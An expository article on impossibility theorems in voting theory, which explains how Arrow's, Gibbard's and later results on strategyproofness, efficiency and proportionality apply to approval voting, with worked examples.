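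Harvey Mudd College's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* states that the theorem applies only to methods in which voters rank all the candidates, and so not to approval voting or plurality. This is a fair account of Arrow's definitions, but falling outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that the choice between A and B is independent of C. STAR and equal cumulative voting fall outside it on the same grounds, and under both, a grade for C can decide between A and B. Plurality is also outside the theorem, and most people would agree that it has spoilers.

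### What Arrow said in 2012

Arrow came to accept that grading is a different case. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, interviewed him in October 2012 (*Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*). In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he described a way of voting "which is not included in my theorem". Instead of ranking the candidates, each voter calls one good, another not good, another very good and another bad. Arrow spoke of "three or four classes" and said that this "changes the nature of voting". His examples were ordinary adjectives, so the graded ballots he described needn't contain any cardinal information.

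According to *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, Arrow thought that score voting with three or four levels was probably the best way to elect a single winner. He was not endorsing approval voting, which has only two levels and so can't express any of the rankings in Condorcet's example.

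## Which impossibility theorems still apply to approval voting?

Whether or not Arrow's theorem applies to approval voting, a later theorem about strategic voting does. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) for any procedure in which people choose among actions and their choices determine a single outcome without chance. The actions can be anything, including approval ballots, lists of scores, and rankings.

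### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard called such a procedure a game form. Each person i has a set Sᵢ of possible actions, and a function g gives an outcome for every combination of actions, one from each person:

g: S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X.

Under approval voting with three candidates, each Sᵢ contains the eight possible ballots, and g counts the approvals and breaks ties in some fixed way. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the other definitions:

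- An action is dominant for a person with a given ranking of the outcomes if, whatever the others do, no other action would lead to an outcome that person prefers.
- A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant action for every ranking they might hold.
- A dictator is someone who has, for each possible outcome, an action that guarantees it.

Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. Approval voting has no dictator when there are three or more voters, since the others can outvote any one voter. So with three or more candidates, approval voting isn't straightforward, which means that for some rankings a voter's best ballot depends on how the others vote.

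The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, is about voters who submit rankings. If at least three candidates can win and there is no dictator, some voter will sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. As usually stated, the theorem doesn't directly cover approval voting, where a voter who ranks the candidates ABC has two sincere ballots. To call a vote false, we must specify which action would honestly express each ranking, and Vlek notes that a game form doesn't include this information. Gibbard's theorem applies without this information, but its conclusion is weaker, because a voter with no dominant ballot may still never have a reason to vote insincerely.

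### How the proof uses Arrow's theorem

Suppose g is straightforward and has at least three possible outcomes. For each voter and each ranking, pick a dominant action. Every profile of rankings now leads to an outcome, and Gibbard used these outcomes to build a collective ranking.

The comparison of x with y uses an altered ranking for each voter, with x and y at the top in that voter's own order and all the other outcomes below in one fixed order. If a voter is indifferent between x and y, the fixed order also decides which goes first. Then x ranks above y if the voters' dominant actions for these altered rankings lead to x.

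The comparison satisfies IIA because the altered rankings depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. It also satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone prefers x to y, then x is first in every altered ranking. Since x is a possible outcome, some combination of actions leads to it. If the voters switch one at a time from those actions to their dominant ones, the outcome remains x after each switch, because a dominant action does at least as well as the action it replaces and every voter puts x first.

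Gibbard showed that the comparisons also form a ranking, so by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator, who is also a dictator under g. Arrow's theorem therefore has a consequence for approval voting even if approval voting isn't a social welfare function.

### The nine voters again

Four voters rank the candidates ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CBA. Their sincere ballots can elect any of the three candidates, and each camp's best ballot depends on how the other camps vote. Suppose the ABC voters approve only A.

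| CBA voters approve | BCA voters approve | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | B | 4 | 5 | 2 | B |
| B, C | B, C | 4 | 5 | 5 | B and C tie |
| C | B | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| C | B, C | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

If the CBA voters approve both B and C, the BCA voters do best to approve only B, their favourite, who then wins. If the CBA voters approve only C, the BCA voters have to approve C as well, or A, their least favourite, will win. The CBA voters face the same problem with B and C swapped. Each camp wants the other to approve two candidates, but if neither does, A wins with four approvals, although five of the nine voters rank A last.

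Gibbard's theorem is about individual voters, and one voter can be in the same position as the whole BCA camp. Suppose the tie-breaking order is A, C, B. Two of the three BCA voters approve both B and C, and the third has yet to vote.

- If the CBA voters approve both B and C, all three candidates have four approvals. Approving B alone elects B. Approving B and C gives each of them five, and C wins the tie.
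- If the CBA voters approve only C, the totals for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 4. Approving B alone leaves A and C tied, and A wins. Approving B and C elects C.

No ballot is best in both cases, because approving B alone is the only way to elect B in the first but elects A in the second.

In the last row of the table C is winning, but the ABC voters, who prefer B to C, could elect B by approving B too. A misleading poll could therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

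### Strategy without lying

Everyone in this example votes sincerely and decides only how far down their ranking to approve. Under plurality voting, a voter may do best to abandon a favourite who can't win. Brams and Fishburn proved that an approval ballot is admissible exactly when it includes all of the voter's favourites and none of the voter's last choices, so an approval voter never has to abandon a favourite.

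With four or more candidates, a voter who knows all the other ballots might still gain by skipping someone in the middle. Endriss looked for such cases, and a computer search of 65 four-candidate situations found only one where this might happen. In that situation, the voter ranks the candidates ABCD, and the others have given B and D ten approvals each and A and C nine each. Approving only A produces a tie between A, B and D, and approving A and B elects B. Approving A and C, which is insincere because it skips B, produces a four-way tie.

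Suppose officials break ties by drawing lots, and let a, b, c and d be the voter's utilities for the four candidates. The four-way tie has an expected utility of (a + b + c + d)/4. It beats the three-way tie only if 3c > a + b + d, and it beats B only if a + c + d > 3b. Adding the two inequalities gives 4c > 4b, which is impossible because the voter prefers B to C, so the insincere ballot never helps the voter.

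Endriss proved the same for any number of candidates, provided that officials draw lots to break ties and the voter maximises expected utility and knows everyone else's ballot. Without that knowledge, approving A and C can be the best choice, as in Brams and Fishburn's example of a voter who is unsure which pair of candidates is ahead. Endriss's result gives approval voting an advantage over plurality voting, but it doesn't help the BCA voters, who have to choose between two sincere ballots.

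### The exception for two classes

The strategy-proofness condition in Gibbard's theorem requires a dominant action for every ranking a voter might hold. If voters sort the candidates into only two classes, approval voting gives each voter a dominant ballot, which approves everyone in the upper class and nobody else. Approving a candidate can change the result only by making that candidate win, which can't hurt the voter if the candidate is in the upper class and can't help if the candidate is in the lower class. The argument fails when a voter has three levels, with A above B and B above C, because approving B can make B defeat A as well as C.

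Brams and Fishburn compared approval voting with every method in which voters mark candidates without ranking them and the only restriction is how many they may mark. Only approval voting gives every voter with two-level preferences a single admissible ballot. None of these methods does so for a voter with three or more preference levels.

Approval voting is strategyproof on the same preferences that let it meet Arrow's conditions other than unrestricted domain. In a paper on two-level preferences, Vorsatz used strategyproofness to characterise approval voting. An earlier version of that paper, *Approval voting on dichotomous preferences* (Vorsatz, 2006), makes the connection with Arrow explicit through an intermediate result that relates the strategyproofness of a rule for picking winners to IIA and monotonicity in the corresponding social welfare function. *Approval voting and fixed electorate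 with dichotomous preferences* (Sato, 2019) later gave similar characterisations for a fixed set of voters, answering a question that Vorsatz had left open.

With two-level preferences, a group also cannot make every member better off by misreporting. Each member would gain only if their honest ballot approved the new winner and not the old one. The group's honest ballots would therefore already give the new winner the largest possible advantage over the old one, so changing them could not help the new winner.

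But a group can succeed if some members gain and none lose. Suppose voter 1 approves A and B, voter 2 approves A, voter 3 approves B, and B wins the tie-break. If voter 1, who is indifferent between A and B, drops B as a favour to voter 2, A wins. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that immunity to such favours conflicts with Pareto efficiency when voters cast approval ballots. With only two alternatives, some rules achieve both.

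### Does chance help?

Approval voting with random tie-breaking falls outside the 1973 theorem, but Gibbard covered rules that use chance in two later papers. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn strict rankings into a probability of winning for each candidate. If nobody can gain by misreporting, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either responds to only one voter or can elect only one of two particular candidates. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to actions other than ranking candidates, as long as each person has finitely many to choose from.

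One such lottery draws one of the nine voters at random and elects that voter's favourite, so A wins with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them, so B wins with probability 2/3 and C with 1/3. Neither gives anyone a reason to lie, but the first often elects a candidate whom most voters rank last, and the second can elect someone whom everybody likes less than a candidate who wasn't drawn. Breaking ties by lot doesn't make approval voting a lottery of this kind, so it still isn't straightforward.

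### Reporting how strongly one feels

Score voting asks for more information than approval voting, but voters have a reason to distort it. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, consider rules that turn everyone's reported utilities into a winner or a lottery over the candidates. They assume the following:

- There are at least two voters and two candidates, and nobody can pay anyone else.
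- Each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Voters know their own utilities but have only probabilistic beliefs about other people's.
- The joint distribution of everyone's utilities has a density and covers every possible combination. One voter's utilities may be correlated with another's in any way consistent with this.

A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if, before voters learn their own utilities, no other rule would give some voter more expected utility and no voter less. It is Bayesian incentive compatible if telling the truth maximises each voter's expected utility when everyone else tells the truth. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that only a dictatorial rule meets both conditions.

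An efficient rule must choose the candidate with the largest weighted sum of utilities, with a fixed weight for each voter. Unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of at most half the total. That voter can exaggerate by reporting 1 for their favourite and 0 for their last choice, whatever the true values. This never hurts them, and it has some chance of changing the result in their favour because the other voters' utilities could be anything.

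The theorem holds even with two candidates, where Gibbard's doesn't apply. Majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie in that case, but it isn't ex ante efficient, because it counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. A two-candidate score election also becomes a majority vote if voters exaggerate fully.

The result also limits approval voting, even though approval ballots don't report utilities. Suppose each voter has a method for choosing an approval ballot that is best given the others' methods. If voters instead reported their utilities to officials, who used those methods to fill in the ballots, nobody would gain by lying. This procedure would therefore be incentive compatible, so it can't be efficient unless one voter always gets their favourite.

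Under the third assumption, exact indifference has probability zero, which rules out two-level preferences. If every voter's utilities were either 0 or 1, honest approval voting would elect the candidate with the largest total utility, and no voter would have a reason to lie. The theorem also covers only a single decision. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2007 result by Jackson and Sonnenschein that linking many independent decisions of the same kind can come close to efficiency.

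### Electing a committee

When voters fill several seats at once, the result is a set of winners instead of a ranking, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The simplest method gives the k seats to the k candidates with the most approvals. Suppose there are three seats, five voters approve A, B and C, and four approve only D. A, B and C win every seat, and nearly half the voters get no candidate they approved. But if voters care only about how many of their approved candidates win, nobody can gain under this method by misreporting which candidates they approve.

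Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that no rule can combine this resistance to strategy with proportional representation, even when both requirements are very weak:

- Proportionality: suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k of the n voters approve only c, then c wins a seat.
- Strategyproofness: a voter who leaves approved candidates off the ballot can't keep all the approved winners they would have had and gain another.
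- Weak efficiency: nobody without approvals wins a seat if enough other candidates have some.

These conditions are incompatible when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by k. Proportional Approval Voting, for example, counts 1 for a voter with one approved winner, 1 + 1/2 for two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 for three and so on, and picks the committee with the largest total. Suppose three voters approve A, B and C, and two approve A, B and D. With three seats, the committee ABC scores 8.5 and ABD about 8.2, so ABC wins. If one of the last two voters instead approves only D, ABC scores 7 and ABD about 7.3, so that voter gets all three candidates they like by leaving two of them off the ballot.

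Peters found the smallest case, with three voters and four candidates, using a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The proof is short enough to check by hand. Voter 1 approves A and B, voter 2 approves C, and voter 3 approves D. Proportionality gives two of the three seats to C and D, and we can suppose the third goes to A. If voter 2 also approves A, the committee must stay the same, because a lemma guarantees D's seat and any other committee with D would give voter 2 a reason to drop A again. If voter 1 then drops A, proportionality gives seats to B and D, and the third must go to C, since otherwise voter 1 would have gained B and kept A. More steps like these eventually give voter 3 a way to gain by returning to the original ballots, which contradicts strategyproofness.

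The restriction on the number of voters is needed at least in small elections, where the program found rules that satisfy the conditions for other numbers of voters. Peters removes the restriction for elections with at least k² voters by strengthening proportionality so that slightly smaller groups also earn a seat. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) finds a similar conflict when voters approve parties that can each win several seats, though it assumes a much stronger form of strategyproofness. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that even giving the seats to the candidates with the most approvals stops being strategyproof when voters have finer preferences than their ballots can express, such as preferring one approved candidate to another.
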